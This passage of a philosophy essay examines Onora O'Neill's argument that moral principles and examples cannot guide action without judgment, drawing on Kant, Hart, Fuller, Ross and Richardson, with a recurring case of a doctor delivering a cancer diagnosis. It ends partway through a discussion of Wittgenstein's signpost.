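# Why moral principles and examples cannot guide action without judgment

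## The argument and the words it uses

In moral philosophy, a principle is a general statement that morality requires, forbids or permits a type of act, or that an act's being of that type counts for or against doing it. "Keep your promises" is one. People also learn how to act from examples, such as the conduct of a parent or the story of someone who went badly wrong. Philosophers have long argued over whether principles or examples matter more, and some have held that moral thinking needs only one of them.

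Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher best known for her work on Immanuel Kant, argued in the 1980s that neither moral principles nor examples are enough to guide action. A person still has to connect the general principle or past example to the situation she faces. Philosophers use the word "judgment" both for the ability to make this connection and for a single exercise of that ability.

O'Neill (1986) makes the argument in little more than a page of *The Power of Example*, building it from remarks Kant made in the late eighteenth century. Two of her sentences contain most of it. The first is "Ostension, as is well known, is always equivocal and requires interpretation." Ostension means explaining something by pointing to an instance of it, and people can always take the pointing in more than one way. A few lines later she concludes, "Neither principles nor examples alone can guide action."

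"Alone" here means "without judgment". O'Neill has just written that applying a principle always takes judgment, and so does using an example as a guide, so a person with plenty of both still needs judgment. The word is easy to misread because it could also suggest that principles and examples would suffice if used together.

### A doctor with bad news

A small case from O'Neill's later work shows what is at stake better than the grand dilemmas do. Someone has to break bad news honestly, without undermining the hearer's confidence, but also without so much euphemism that the hearer misses the message. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the case in its review of her 2018 book, *From Principles to Practice*.

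Suppose a doctor has to tell a patient this afternoon that his cancer has returned after treatment. She accepts the principle "do not deceive patients". She has also watched a senior colleague handle the same task well with a retired teacher. He sat down, asked the teacher what she already suspected, said plainly that the cancer was back, and then kept quiet for a long time while she and her daughter took it in.

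The principle is sound, and the colleague is good at this. But when the doctor opens the door, she still has to choose what to say and how fast to say it, to a man who is younger than the teacher and has come alone.

### Hypothetical and ostensive examples

O'Neill takes from Kant a distinction between two German words for "example", *Beispiel* and *Exempel*, though she notes that he did not always keep to it.

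A hypothetical example is an imagined type of act, described in general terms. Kant's include cheating a gullible customer and systematically refusing to help others. Any number of actual frauds would fit the first description, since it doesn't specify a particular customer or shop. O'Neill therefore counts hypothetical examples as principles themselves, though narrower ones. A textbook's "doctor who tells a dying patient that the tests look fine" is also a hypothetical example.

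An ostensive example is an actual act, person or life that someone points to as a model or a warning. O'Neill mentions the life of Christ, taken as a pattern to imitate, and another person's action, taken as a cautionary tale. A person held up for imitation is an exemplar. The colleague's conversation with the retired teacher is an ostensive example, and the colleague may also be an exemplar for the younger doctor.

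On Kant's view, neither sort has any place in the decision itself. A person deciding what to do tests her proposed principle against the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, which requires her (roughly) to act only on principles that she could will everyone to adopt. Examples help earlier, while she is still learning. Kant compares them to a *Gängelwagen*, the wheeled frame in which small children learn to walk. This explains why his own examples are so thin. An illustration has to be simple, even a caricature, to make its point, and O'Neill adds that more detail would spoil it for teaching and still not make it fully specific.

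Hypothetical examples are principles, so they share whatever limits principles have. O'Neill therefore needs a separate argument only for ostensive examples.

### The premises

An act that someone actually performs is *determinate*, meaning that every detail of it is fixed, such as its exact time, the tone of voice and the choice of words. A description is *indeterminate* if more than one possible act would satisfy it. O'Neill writes in continuous prose, but her argument can be divided into these steps.

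On principles:

1. A principle describes a type of act.
2. An act that someone does is determinate in every detail.
3. Any description of a type of act fits more than one possible act.

So no principle fixes, without help, exactly which act to do.

On ostensive examples:

4. A model has countless features.
5. No new case shares all of them.
6. Pointing to the model does not settle which features matter.
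7. Anyone who states which features matter gives a general description, and by premise 3 that description fits more than one possible act.

So no ostensive example fixes, without help, exactly which act to do.

On judgment:

8. There are no complete rules for the judgment that both principles and examples call for.

O'Neill has held the first three premises for decades. Her article *Normativity and Practical Judgement* (2007) restates them briefly: norms are indeterminate, acts are particular and determinate, and therefore a norm cannot fully specify an act. Kant made the same point before her. *Reflections of Reason*, Dunn's (2023) study of Kant on practical judgment, quotes his remark that the moral law can prescribe "only the maxim of actions, not actions themselves", a maxim being the principle on which a person acts. Dunn explains the remark with two terms from modern philosophy. Reason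 recommends an act-type, which is a kind of act, such as telling a patient the truth, and somebody then has to produce an act-token, which is one dated performance of it.

The doctor can see how premise 3 applies even before she enters the room. She could avoid deceiving the patient by giving him the result in her first sentence, or by asking what he fears and starting from his answer. She could bring up survival figures, or wait until he asks. None of these choices breaks the rule against deception. She could adopt a longer rule that doctors should give such news truthfully, in private, sitting down, and on the day the result arrives. Fewer acts would satisfy it, but a great many still would.

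So she thinks of her colleague instead. He sat down and waited. He also had his sleeves rolled up, it was a Tuesday, and he had known the teacher for eleven years. Some of these features made the conversation go well, others were incidental, and a few could be either. If the eleven years mattered, she can't count on the same approach working, because she met her patient in March. She remembers the conversation in detail, but she can't tell from the memory alone which details were important.

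The doctor might ask her colleague, and he might answer, "I let her set the pace." This answer is useful, but it is also a principle. A doctor can let a patient set the pace in many ways, and some patients give no sign of what pace they want. Premise 7 describes this move from an example to a principle. O'Neill writes that anyone who applies an example to a new case must be guided by some understanding of its morally significant aspects, and that this understanding is "necessarily indeterminate". The colleague acted in one determinate way, but the doctor can take from his act only an indeterminate understanding to apply to other patients.

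The two halves of the argument are linked because premise 7 depends on premise 3. A critic who could produce a description that fitted only one possible act could answer both halves, since she could make her principles that exact and say exactly what to copy from a model.

The first seven premises do not support premise 8. They show only that principles and examples need a supplement. Someone could accept them all and reply that the supplement is more rules, such as a manual for applying the principles or a checklist for comparing cases. Kant denied that such a manual could ever be complete, since its rules would themselves need applying. On O'Neill's modest reading, he presumably meant that judging has no algorithm (a finite list of steps that gives an answer for every input without further discretion) and that nobody can acquire judgment through formal instruction. He still thought people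 could improve their judgment, since he says that examples sharpen it and recommends setting children tricky moral questions to practise on. The premise is therefore compatible with medical schools training doctors to break bad news, but not with a protocol that would leave the doctor nothing to judge.

### What "cannot guide" means

"Neither principles nor examples alone can guide action" has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a principle or an example does not determine a single act. On the strong reading, it gives no direction at all. The premises support only the weak reading, because a description that fits many acts need not fit every act. "Do not deceive patients" forbids the doctor to say that the scan was clear. It also forbids a vague phrase like "some changes we'll keep an eye on" if she chooses it so that the patient will go home reassured. The principle gives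 her a good deal of guidance, even though it does not settle exactly what she should say.

O'Neill holds only the weak reading. In the 1986 article she calls principles indispensable, but adds that nobody has to imagine that they "make our decisions for us". She is clearer still in an encyclopedia entry, *Universalism in ethics*. O'Neill (1998) writes there that no principle of action can prescribe with total specificity. "Tell the truth", for example, leaves open what to say, to whom and when, and "Pay your debts" leaves open the means of repayment. Principles constrain action without picking out a single course of action. She calls the familiar complaint that universal principles abstract from differences between cases "true, but not damaging". According to a summary of her article *Practical Principles & Practical Judgment* (2001), principles set broad requirements for people to live up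 to but are not "algorithms for living".

Her wording changes. In 1986 she wrote that principles alone cannot guide action. *Principles, practical judgement and institutions* (O'Neill, 2000) claims that principles *can* guide action when linked to a plausible account of practical judgment, and the encyclopedia entry says that abstract principles can guide it. She seems to be using "guide" differently rather than changing her mind. In the 1986 sentence, guiding means taking a person all the way to an act, while in the later ones it means limiting and directing what she does. A reader who saw only the 1986 sentence could understandably think it meant that principles alone cannot even limit or direct action.

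The strong reading would also support one of the objections made by O'Neill's critics. These critics commonly object either that universal principles are too abstract to offer any guidance or that they demand the same rigid conduct of everyone in every situation. O'Neill points out that the two objections cannot both be true of the same principle. If principles gave no direction at all, the first objection would be correct.

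O'Neill's treatment of a case from Jean-Paul Sartre fits the weak reading too. Sartre, the French existentialist, described a young man torn between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French, and used him to show that moral codes cannot decide for us. O'Neill accepts that the young man's principles do not settle what he should do. But readers can see his dilemma only if they understand why both devotion to a parent and duty to a country matter.

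The strong reading is closer to the truth for examples than for principles. A visitor who watched the colleague with no idea what he was supposed to be a model of might learn nothing, or might copy something irrelevant, such as his rolled-up sleeves. But the doctor knows roughly what she was watching for, so the memory does partly guide her, as a principle does.

### The opponents

O'Neill aimed the article at two groups of philosophers who, in her view, had each kept half of what moral thinking needs.

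The Wittgensteinians, mostly British writers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, relied on examples without theory. Peter Winch, the most prominent of them, held that all we can do is look at particular examples and see what we want to say about them, since no general rules determine that in advance. The Wittgensteinians took their examples mainly from novels, and O'Neill objects that a reader of *Crime and Punishment* never has to decide whether to turn Raskolnikov in. Someone with a real decision to make must first work out whether an example is relevant to it, and the more detailed the example, the less likely it is to match clearly. O'Neill does not see how anyone could do this without principles or theory to indicate which similarities matter.

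Writers of "problem-centred" ethics, which was strongest in the United States, did have principles, and applied them to public questions such as civil disobedience, affirmative action and new biotechnology. According to O'Neill, their weakness was that they took the problems in the terms that lawyers, administrators and doctors already used. O'Neill (2004) later wrote in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* that acts fall under many descriptions, and that act descriptions may have many instances. The hospital may record the doctor's afternoon as "disclosure of results", but it is equally true that a frightened man is about to hear the worst news of his life with nobody beside him. A description that picks out what matters morally in a situation is an *appraisal*, and until the doctor has one she cannot tell which of her principles apply.

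"Principles without appraisals are empty; appraisals without principles are impotent", O'Neill concludes in the 1986 article. There, people use judgment both to arrive at an appraisal and to choose an act that satisfies the principle. She later reserved the name "practical judgment" for the choosing.

Hardly anybody argues that principles are enough without judgment. By 1998 O'Neill saw the serious disagreement as being over whether ethics needs principles as well as judgment, or whether, as particularists think, judgment of the particular case is enough. She also conceded that both sides have found it hard to explain how judgment works.

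## Why a moral principle leaves open what to do

A doctor can accept the principle "do not deceive patients" and still not know what to say to one of her patients. The principle is broad, so many different things she could say to him would be honest. She may also be unsure whether a particular remark or silence would count as deceiving him. And she may know exactly what honesty requires but find that it conflicts with something else she owes him.

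O'Neill's premises about principles concern only breadth. Unclear application and conflict are separate problems, which a principle could have even if only a few acts satisfied it. The distinction matters because breadth provides the weakest argument of the three that people need judgment.

### Whether the doctor can just pick

One might grant that many acts can satisfy a principle but object that this breadth is harmless. If ten acts all satisfy a principle, a person who does any one of them has satisfied it, so she can simply pick one, as she would pick a carton of milk from a shelf of identical cartons. Picking a carton takes no skill, and she needs no reason to prefer one to another.

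The objection is right about many prohibitions, since anyone who wants to comply can see how. A doctor can obey "do not steal from the hospital pharmacy" all afternoon without thinking about it, whatever else she is doing. *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (O'Neill, 2004), abridged from a 1980 essay, gives harder examples. Where a famine has led to rationing, nobody may cheat to get more than her share, hoard unallocated food or divert relief supplies. Refusing to do these things may cost a person her life, but in the plain cases the difficulty is finding the courage to comply.

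The duty to help others, on O'Neill's account of Kantian ethics, requires people to further some of the things that others are trying to achieve. Nobody can further all of them, because people want too much and some of what they want is incompatible, so which ones to support is "a matter for judgment and discretion". Buying a tennis racquet to play with a friend who never has enough partners and sharing a cloak with someone who is too cold to travel are both kind acts. O'Neill thinks that helping people who cannot yet pursue any plans of their own has a stronger claim than joining in the plans of those who can. On that view, someone who chose between kind acts at random would sometimes neglect the person with the stronger claim.

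A defender of picking can answer that the cloak is better because of a second principle, about basic needs. In that case the example shows only that one principle is too few, and a person with enough principles can pick from whatever acts remain. This reply is fair, but it does not address the doctor's duty to inform the patient.

Informing someone requires getting them to understand. If a doctor says "the biopsy was positive", she has said something true in words that doctors use every day, but the patient may go home thinking that positive means good. She has to pay attention to him to find even one way of informing him, before she can choose among several. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on O'Neill's book lists the kind of question she needs to ask, including how well he understands gentle hints and how well he faces bad news. Showing respect depends on the patient in much the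 same way, since a hand on the arm comforts one patient and seems presumptuous to another.

So the objection holds for the principle "do not deceive patients" but not for "inform patients". The doctor could avoid deceiving the patient by never going into the room. When she tries to tell the patient the news, most of the sentences she could use are honest, but many of those would not get the news across.

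O'Neill's remarks about picking don't show that every choice among compliant acts needs judgment. In the 1986 article she asks whether a person who decides is just picking an option or is affirming where she stands and what she is, and adds that a decision reached by tossing a coin would be "something entirely different". This supports her argument there that principles matter to decisions. But a doctor who tosses a coin to choose between two identical chairs has done nothing wrong, and in an emergency she would be wrong to stop and compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* quotes Arpaly and Schroeder on this: "Sometimes we should not deliberate about what to do, and just drive". O'Neill later complains, in *Normativity and Practical Judgement*, that some accounts reduce practical judgment to blind, unreasoned picking, and says its task is instead to find acts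 that satisfy several norms at once.

### Vehicles in the park

The standard example of unclear application comes from law. In 1958, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart said general words have a core of settled meaning, where everyone agrees that they apply, and a penumbra, where it is doubtful whether they do. He thought a judge deciding a case in the penumbra has to make some law as well as apply it.

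Everyone may know how many wheels the roller skates have and how fast they go, and still not know whether the rule forbids them. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, calls this practical indeterminacy, where knowing the facts and the language is not enough to tell whether the word applies. It differs from breadth, which lets a driver obey the rule in many ways, such as parking outside, turning round or selling the car, all of which clearly comply.

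More exact wording helps, but it still leaves doubts about how a rule applies. Endicott opens with an Ontario regulation that bans taking or possessing a bullfrog in certain areas unless its tibia, the shin bone, is at least five centimetres long. That limit is more exact than "large" or "adult", but a bullfrog might have one tibia above it and one below, or a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. Endicott also finds doubts in the regulation's ordinary words, such as whether "person" includes a company, and whether the person or the frog has to be in Ottawa.

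The doctor has the same trouble with "deceive". Suppose the patient sits down and says, "So we caught it early again," when they did not. The doctor lets the remark pass for a moment so that he can take off his coat and settle. She hasn't deceived him if she corrects it ten seconds later, but she has if she never does. It is hard to believe that waiting turns into deceiving at a particular second. Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough of them does. The hospital could require its doctors to correct a patient's false beliefs within two minutes, but somebody would still have to judge whether "it's a bit more complicated than that" counted as a correction.

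None of this makes language wholly indeterminate. Endicott rejects that idea and argues that, on a careful reading, even the theorists who seem to hold it concede that some cases are clear. The doctor who says "The scan was clear" would be lying under any theory of meaning. But doubtful cases do arise where breadth caused no trouble. O'Neill remarks in the famine essay that anyone can see what is coercive about threatening a man with serious injury. It is far harder to say when a trade negotiation, which often includes some element of threat, has become coercive. An aid official who intends to obey the prohibition on coercion may still be unable to tell whether she is obeying it.

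Endicott suggests that a vague word applies to whatever is sufficiently similar to its clear examples, and he connects "sufficiently" with evaluation. If he is right, the doctor has to decide whether her silence is close enough to lying by considering what is wrong with lying to a patient and whether her silence does the same wrong, not by thinking harder about the word "deceive".

Even that may not always produce an answer. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes a person who cannot find out what she ought to do from one for whom it is indeterminate. The first is missing a fact, but the second has no such fact to find, and Williams asks what moral guidance anybody could give her. A doctor who needs to know how much her patient has already guessed can ask him. If it is indeterminate whether thirty seconds of silence is too long, no question will settle it, and she must still either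 speak or stay silent.

### Clear words and wrong results

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart in the same year with a counterexample. Suppose some local people want to set up a truck that soldiers used in the Second World War as a memorial in the park. A truck belongs in the core of "vehicle" if anything does. Yet it seems odd to say the rule obviously forbids the memorial, since whoever made the rule was presumably thinking about noise, fumes and accidents. Fuller concluded that people rely on a rule's purpose even when its words look plain, and that Hart's easy cases are easy only because the rule's purpose is so obvious in them that nobody stops to think about it.

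A follower of Hart can say that the rule does forbid the truck and that the council should grant an exemption. This reply has some force in law, because a legislature chose those words and people plan their lives around them. It is weaker for moral principles. Suppose a nurse gets a patient out of his room by telling him he has to come down the corridor for one more blood-pressure reading, so that his grandchildren can bring in a birthday cake. She has deceived him in the ordinary sense of the word. But someone who objected that she had broken the principle "do not deceive patients" would have missed its point, and he would have no enacted text to fall back on.

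Aristotle made a related observation about law in the fourth century BC. In Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes equity as the correction of a law where its generality makes it wrong. Laws have to be general, but on some subjects no general statement is correct for every case. The lawgiver therefore provides for what usually happens, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the lawgiver or the law. A fair-minded person decides an unforeseen case as the lawgiver would have if he had been present. Aristotle compares this to the way builders on Lesbos measured irregular stones with a strip of lead that bent to fit them.

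O'Neill holds that a principle leaves several acts open, whereas Aristotle holds that a general law can rule out the right act, so that a person who simply followed it would do wrong. The memorial and the birthday cake are Aristotle's sort of case. They also require more judgment, because the nurse has to recognise that the clear words do not decide the matter here. In an earlier book, quoted in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024), Aristotle leaves it to the people acting to "consider what is appropriate to the occasion", as doctors and navigators do.

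Hart and Fuller argued about how rules work, and psychologists can study how people use them. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) measured how much a rule's text and its purpose each influenced people's decisions about whether someone had broken it. Some conditions favoured spontaneous answers and others analytic ones. The text had more influence overall, but the rule's moral purpose affected people's interpretations under the spontaneous conditions, while under the analytic ones they kept closer to the wording. Struchiner and colleagues conclude that the disagreement between the two schools partly reflects two approaches to reasoning about norms, which vary both between people and within the same person.

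These results don't settle whether Hart or Fuller was right, because people might apply rules badly. But they make it hard to believe that a rule specifies how to apply it. If the same person favours a rule's purpose when she answers at once and its text when she stops to analyse, something other than the rule determines which one counts. The direction of the shift is a little surprising, since one might expect reflection to bring people closer to the purpose. If people apply moral principles the way they apply park rules, a doctor with plenty of time to think might persuade herself to say something that is literally true but leaves the patient uninformed.

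A later study, *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, looked for degrees of application by giving participants pairs of possible vehicles. In one condition they chose the better example of a vehicle, and in another the worse violation. Scores from many such comparisons can place a skateboard between a bus and a pram, whereas a yes-or-no question would force it to one side. Asking the two questions separately is also a good way to investigate Fuller's worry, since his truck would be an excellent example of a vehicle but, arguably, a very poor example of a violation.

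### Conflicts without a ranking

A patient made his doctor promise to give him the survival figures straight away if his cancer ever returned. It has returned, and he is sitting in front of her with shaking hands. She is sure of what she promised and sure that hearing the figures this afternoon would harm him. Her duty to keep her promises now conflicts with her duty not to harm her patients.

W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher who wrote in the first half of the twentieth century, built his moral theory around situations like this. According to Furlan's summary, Ross thought that people have several basic duties, none of which derives from the others:

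- to keep promises and to repair wrongs they have done
- to respond to what others have previously done for them
- to act justly
- to do good to others
- to improve themselves
- not to harm anyone.

Ross called these *prima facie* duties. Each one always counts for or against an act, but another duty can outweigh it. Furlan notes that "prima facie", which means "at first sight", is slightly misleading because it suggests that an outweighed duty was never real. On Ross's view, an outweighed duty still counts. If the doctor holds back the figures despite her promise, she may owe the patient an explanation later.

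Too many acts comply with a broad moral principle for it to determine which one a person should do. When principles conflict, there may be no act that complies with all of them, so she can't simply pick one that does. Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, is in this position.

Ranking the duties would help, but Ross's list does not rank them. According to Furlan, David McNaughton reads Ross as suggesting that some duties are more stringent than others, with not harming people ranked above doing them good, but McNaughton thinks this attempt at an ordering fails. Other philosophers have tried lexical ordering, in which a person must completely satisfy the top principle before considering the next. H. Tristram Engelhardt, for instance, put respect for patients' autonomy (their right to decide for themselves) above beneficence. An ordering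 of this kind gives answers, but it has the serious drawback that the smallest demand of the higher principle overrides any amount of good under the lower one.

The history of how doctors deliver bad news shows that moral principles do little to settle which of them takes priority. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, quotes the British physician Thomas Percival, who wrote in 1803 that if a truthful answer might prove fatal to a patient who asked about his condition, it would be "a gross and unfeeling wrong" to give it. Percival thought the patient's right to the truth was then "suspended, and even annihilated". The American Medical Association modelled its first code of ethics, in 1847, on Percival's book. More recently, as Beauchamp describes, medical ethics has shifted towards patients' rights to the truth and to make their own decisions. A doctor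 trained on Percival and a doctor trained today could both sign a statement that physicians should be truthful and avoid doing harm, and still do opposite things when the same patient asked about his condition.

One of them may well be right. The lack of a built-in ranking doesn't make every ranking equally good, and a modern doctor can say plenty against Percival, starting with the fact that the patient has affairs to put in order. But her argument will be based on what patients need, and she won't find it by rereading the two principles.

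The American philosopher Tom Beauchamp wrote the standard textbook of principle-based medical ethics with James Childress. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence and justice. Beauchamp accepts that judgment is unavoidable when these conflict. People can look for help in a further principle, a procedure, an authority, a weighing of the principles against each other, or a more exact statement of them. In a passage that Furlan quotes, Henry Richardson, another American philosopher, criticizes weighing for its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". If the doctor says that the promise weighs more and her colleague says that it weighs less, neither has given the other a reason. Richardson proposed stating the principles more exactly instead.

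### Making the principle narrower

Richardson introduced *specification* in 1990 as a way of making a general norm detailed enough to use without abandoning it. As Furlan sets out the definition, one norm specifies another if it meets three conditions:

1. Whatever satisfies the specified norm, read as having no exceptions, also satisfies the original norm read in the same way.
2. The specified norm adds clauses of substance, indicating such things as what, where, when, why, how, by whom or to whom.
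3. The added clauses are relevant to the original norm.

Beauchamp gives the example of a physician who also does research. She has to produce knowledge that will help future patients and act in the best interests of her current ones. These obligations can clash if she enrols her own patients in her study, so the profession might specify that physicians with clinical responsibilities may not use their own patients in research. That rule works until a situation arises in which everyone would be better off if the same physician did both. The profession might then specify the rule again, allowing both roles provided that she tells her patients about them and about any conflict of interest. This adds a new duty of disclosure. Beauchamp expects the process to continue, since new circumstances will require people to specify the norms further.

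The doctor might apply the same method to bad news, starting with "tell patients the truth about their illness" and adding "by giving them the diagnosis in person on the day it arrives, and the survival figures when they ask for them". The added words specify what to tell, when and how, and they are clearly relevant.

Whether the longer norm meets the first condition depends on what the shorter one required. If the truth about an illness includes the survival figures, a doctor could break the shorter norm by following the longer one with a patient who never asks. If the shorter norm always left the amount of detail open, the longer one is a proper specification of it. The doctor has to settle this before she can know whether she has specified her principle or made an exception to it. Specifying the principle was meant to remove the problem of unclear application, but it raises the same problem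 again.

The first condition also limits what specification can do about conflict. Call the acts that satisfy one original norm *P* and the acts that satisfy the other *Q*. Specification narrows these sets to *P′* and *Q′*, where *P′* lies inside *P* and *Q′* lies inside *Q*. Any act in both *P′* and *Q′* is therefore in both *P* and *Q*, so if no act satisfied both original norms, no act satisfies both specified norms. Specification can still help by revealing an unnoticed act that satisfies both norms. Perhaps the doctor can keep her promise by handing over the figures in a sealed envelope and telling the patient that he may open it whenever he likes. But if nothing she could do would both keep the promise and spare him, narrowing the norms won't change that. She would have to change one of them so that it no longer required what it did before.

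Furlan makes a similar complaint, arguing that Richardson cannot hold both that a specified norm satisfies the original and that specification changes a norm's content. As a general claim, this seems too strong, since a narrower norm can be new and still fall wholly within the old one. But Furlan is right about conflicts in which no act satisfies both norms. Richardson could reply that the norms were never absolute, so making an exception does not violate them, but then someone has to judge that the case calls for an exception.

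People also need judgment to choose between specifications. "Give the figures when patients ask for them" and "give the figures at once unless patients ask not to hear them" are both reasonable specifications of the same principle. Furlan points out that specifiers need some way to compare such alternatives, and reports that the bioethicist Robert Veatch suspects them of covertly ranking principles for limited areas. Beauchamp's answer is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous. People start from the moral judgments they are most confident about, then adjust these and their principles to each other until the whole set is coherent. A good specification makes the set more coherent. Beauchamp admits that how to specify and how to justify the result raise "tangled problems".

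Whichever version wins, it is still general. The patient looks up and says, "Is it bad?" Has he asked for the figures?

Furlan cites Hart's view that people who hope to write rules so strict that nobody needs discretion to apply them misunderstand rules. Some hospital protocols deserve this criticism, but Richardson claims only that once people have specified their norms well enough for a given context, simple inspection will "often" show which option to choose. This is plausible, and it makes specification more useful than its critics sometimes allow. For example, a committee writing a rule about physicians doing research on their own patients has time to argue about it, and does much of the judging beforehand, where others can check it. Physicians then don't have to work out the answer alone while they have a study to fill and a patient waiting. Particularists object more radically that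 no finite set of specifications could capture morality, and that dispute needs separate discussion.

### The one best act

Utilitarians seem able to avoid these problems. In its simplest form, their theory has only one principle, which is to do whatever will produce the greatest balance of happiness over misery, so there is no other principle for it to conflict with. Normally just one act will produce the best balance. If several acts tie for best, picking any one of them is harmless.

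This challenge to O'Neill's premises is more serious than it may look, because she needs every description of a type of act to fit more than one possible act. A superlative can narrow a description to a single act. "The act, of all those open to the doctor this afternoon, that would produce the most happiness" appears to fit exactly one, just as "Buy the winning ticket" fits only one ticket in the shop.

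O'Neill replies that no real person can use the utilitarian principle in this way, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' summary of several essays in her 2018 book. Such a person would have to list every option, foresee the likely consequences of each, and find a plausible way to compare the happiness of everyone affected. The doctor's options include every sentence she could say, in every tone and after every length of pause. The option she chooses affects the patient's decision about further treatment, what he tells his family and how he sleeps for months. Even if she knew all these effects, she would still have to compare his peace of mind with his sister's. O'Neill had already written in the famine essay that utilitarian methods can assess every act if the information is available, but are often imprecise because it isn't.

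The reply is convincing about what the doctor can do, but it changes the argument. On O'Neill's account, a principle leaves acts open because it is general, but the utilitarian principle leaves the doctor in doubt because she, like someone buying a lottery ticket, lacks knowledge. To cover both cases, the premise about descriptions should say that any description a person can *apply with what she knows* fits more than one possible act. This premise is less tidy but easier to defend, and it is enough to support the conclusion that the doctor cannot decide what to do from her principles alone.

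Utilitarians reply by distinguishing a standard of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. They say that maximising happiness is the standard. It can be the correct standard even if nobody could calculate with it at a bedside, and even if doctors who tried to would do more harm than doctors who didn't. O'Neill's points about options and consequences don't refute this reply, because they concern what people can work out. To show that utilitarianism has the wrong standard, she needs other arguments. The famine essay includes some, chiefly that utilitarians would sacrifice unwilling people for a greater total of happiness.

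But a doctor who accepts the standard still needs a way of deciding. *The Importance of Examples for Moral Education* describes how the British philosopher R. M. Hare supplied one by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the everyday level, people follow fairly simple rules, and they must be able to tell easily what the rules are and what counts as breaking them. At the critical level, they weigh the preferences of everyone affected by a decision by how strong those preferences are. Critical thinking runs into the difficulties that O'Neill listed, so people can at best approximate it. The everyday rules are general principles, so they too leave open what to do. A utilitarian doctor who follows "be honest with patients" because honesty usually does the most good can explain better than most why the rule matters, but she still has to work out whether a patient who asked "Is it bad?" wanted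 the figures.

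## Why there cannot be a complete set of rules for applying rules

A hospital's protocol might require doctors to give survival figures to patients who ask for them. To settle whether "Is it bad?" counts as asking, the hospital could add a rule that asking how serious the illness is counts as asking for the figures. The doctor would still have to decide whether a patient who says "Is it bad?" is asking how serious his illness is or hoping to hear that it isn't serious. The hospital could write a rule about that too, but the doctor would then have to decide whether that rule applied.

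Kant argued in 1781 that nobody could complete a set of rules for applying rules. The argument is only a few sentences long and appears in *The Analytic of Principles*, in his *Critique of Pure Reason*. It is the main support for O'Neill's last premise, that there are no complete rules for judgment.

### Kant's regress

Kant describes understanding as the power to grasp rules, and judgment as the power to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argues that general logic, which studies the form of thinking regardless of its subject, cannot contain rules for judgment, because any general instructions for telling what falls under a rule would be another rule, which a person would need judgment to apply.

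The argument has these steps:

1. To apply a rule to a case, a person has to decide whether the case falls under it.
2. Suppose she can decide this only by applying a further rule.
3. To apply the further rule, she has to decide whether the case falls under that one.
4. By step 2 she needs a third rule for this, then a fourth, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can apply endlessly many rules before acting, yet people do apply rules.

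So the supposition in step 2 is false. At some point a person decides that a case falls under a rule without applying another rule.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a regress. Adding more rules to the manual does not end it. If the manual has four hundred rules, the doctor has to apply the last one without a further rule to guide her. The last rule could send her back to rule 12, but she turned to it because she needed help applying rule 12. Ending the manual with "apply all these rules, including this one, in the obvious way" would not help either, because she would still have to judge which way was obvious.

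The later rules may still be much easier to apply than the first. A doctor needs less judgment to follow "correct a patient's false beliefs within two minutes" than "do not deceive patients", and a hospital may do a lot of good by adding the easier rule. Kant's argument allows for this, since it shows only that someone has to apply the easier rule too, and that she does so without another rule for applying it.

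Before he wrote the *Critique*, Kant already denied that there can be rules for applying rules. Dunn (2020), in *What is orientation in judgment?*, finds this view in one of Kant's earlier notes on logic. At that stage Kant assigned the task of applying rules to what he called the healthy understanding, and only later to a separate power of judgment.

### A talent that nobody can teach

Kant concludes that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A teacher can give a pupil any number of rules, but the ability to use them has to be the pupil's own. Kant calls this ability mother-wit, and says in a footnote that the lack of it is what people ordinarily call stupidity, for which "there is no remedy". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still stumble when applying them. Kant says this may be because they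 lack the natural ability or because they have not had enough training through examples and real work.

Explaining the physician's bad judgment by poor training is hard to reconcile with the footnote, because if practice could have given him what he lacks, at least some bad judgment has a remedy. The regress shows that teaching cannot consist entirely of stating rules, but it does not show that the ability to judge is inborn. A junior doctor who sits in on forty difficult conversations and discusses each one with a senior colleague afterwards has been taught by any ordinary standard. Kant's "cannot be taught" therefore has to mean "cannot be taught by stating rules", which is true but less pessimistic than his wording suggests.

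Kant says the one great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgment, but he warns that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that they get people used to treating rules as formulas. A student who has learned about deception only from cases in which doctors hid a diagnosis might fail to notice it in a misleading account of a drug's side effects.

A larger difficulty is that Kant uses "judgment" in two senses. In the regress, it means whatever enables a person to apply a rule when she has no rule for applying it. Anyone who can follow a rule has this ability, including a child who stops at a red light. When Kant turns to the physician who stumbles, judgment means a skill that some learned people lack. The regress proves only that rule-followers need the ability the child has. Giving bad news, unlike stopping at a red light, plainly also requires the skill the physician lacks, but the regress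 doesn't prove this.

Margolis (2013), in *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh "Pragmatists"*, says Kant brushed off the regress of rules for applying rules as "a sort of conceptual gnat". He could do so because he thought his transcendental philosophy, the study of the concepts that any experience requires, could specify in advance the cases to which its concepts apply. He thought mathematics could do this too. According to Margolis, philosophers who give up Kant's confidence have more reason to take the regress seriously.

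### The signpost and the pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose followers O'Neill criticised for relying on examples without theory, illustrates the same problem with a signpost in *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953). A walker who reaches it might wonder whether to keep to the road, take the footpath or go across country, and even whether to go the way the finger points or the opposite way. A chain of signposts would not help her, since she could wonder how to follow those too.

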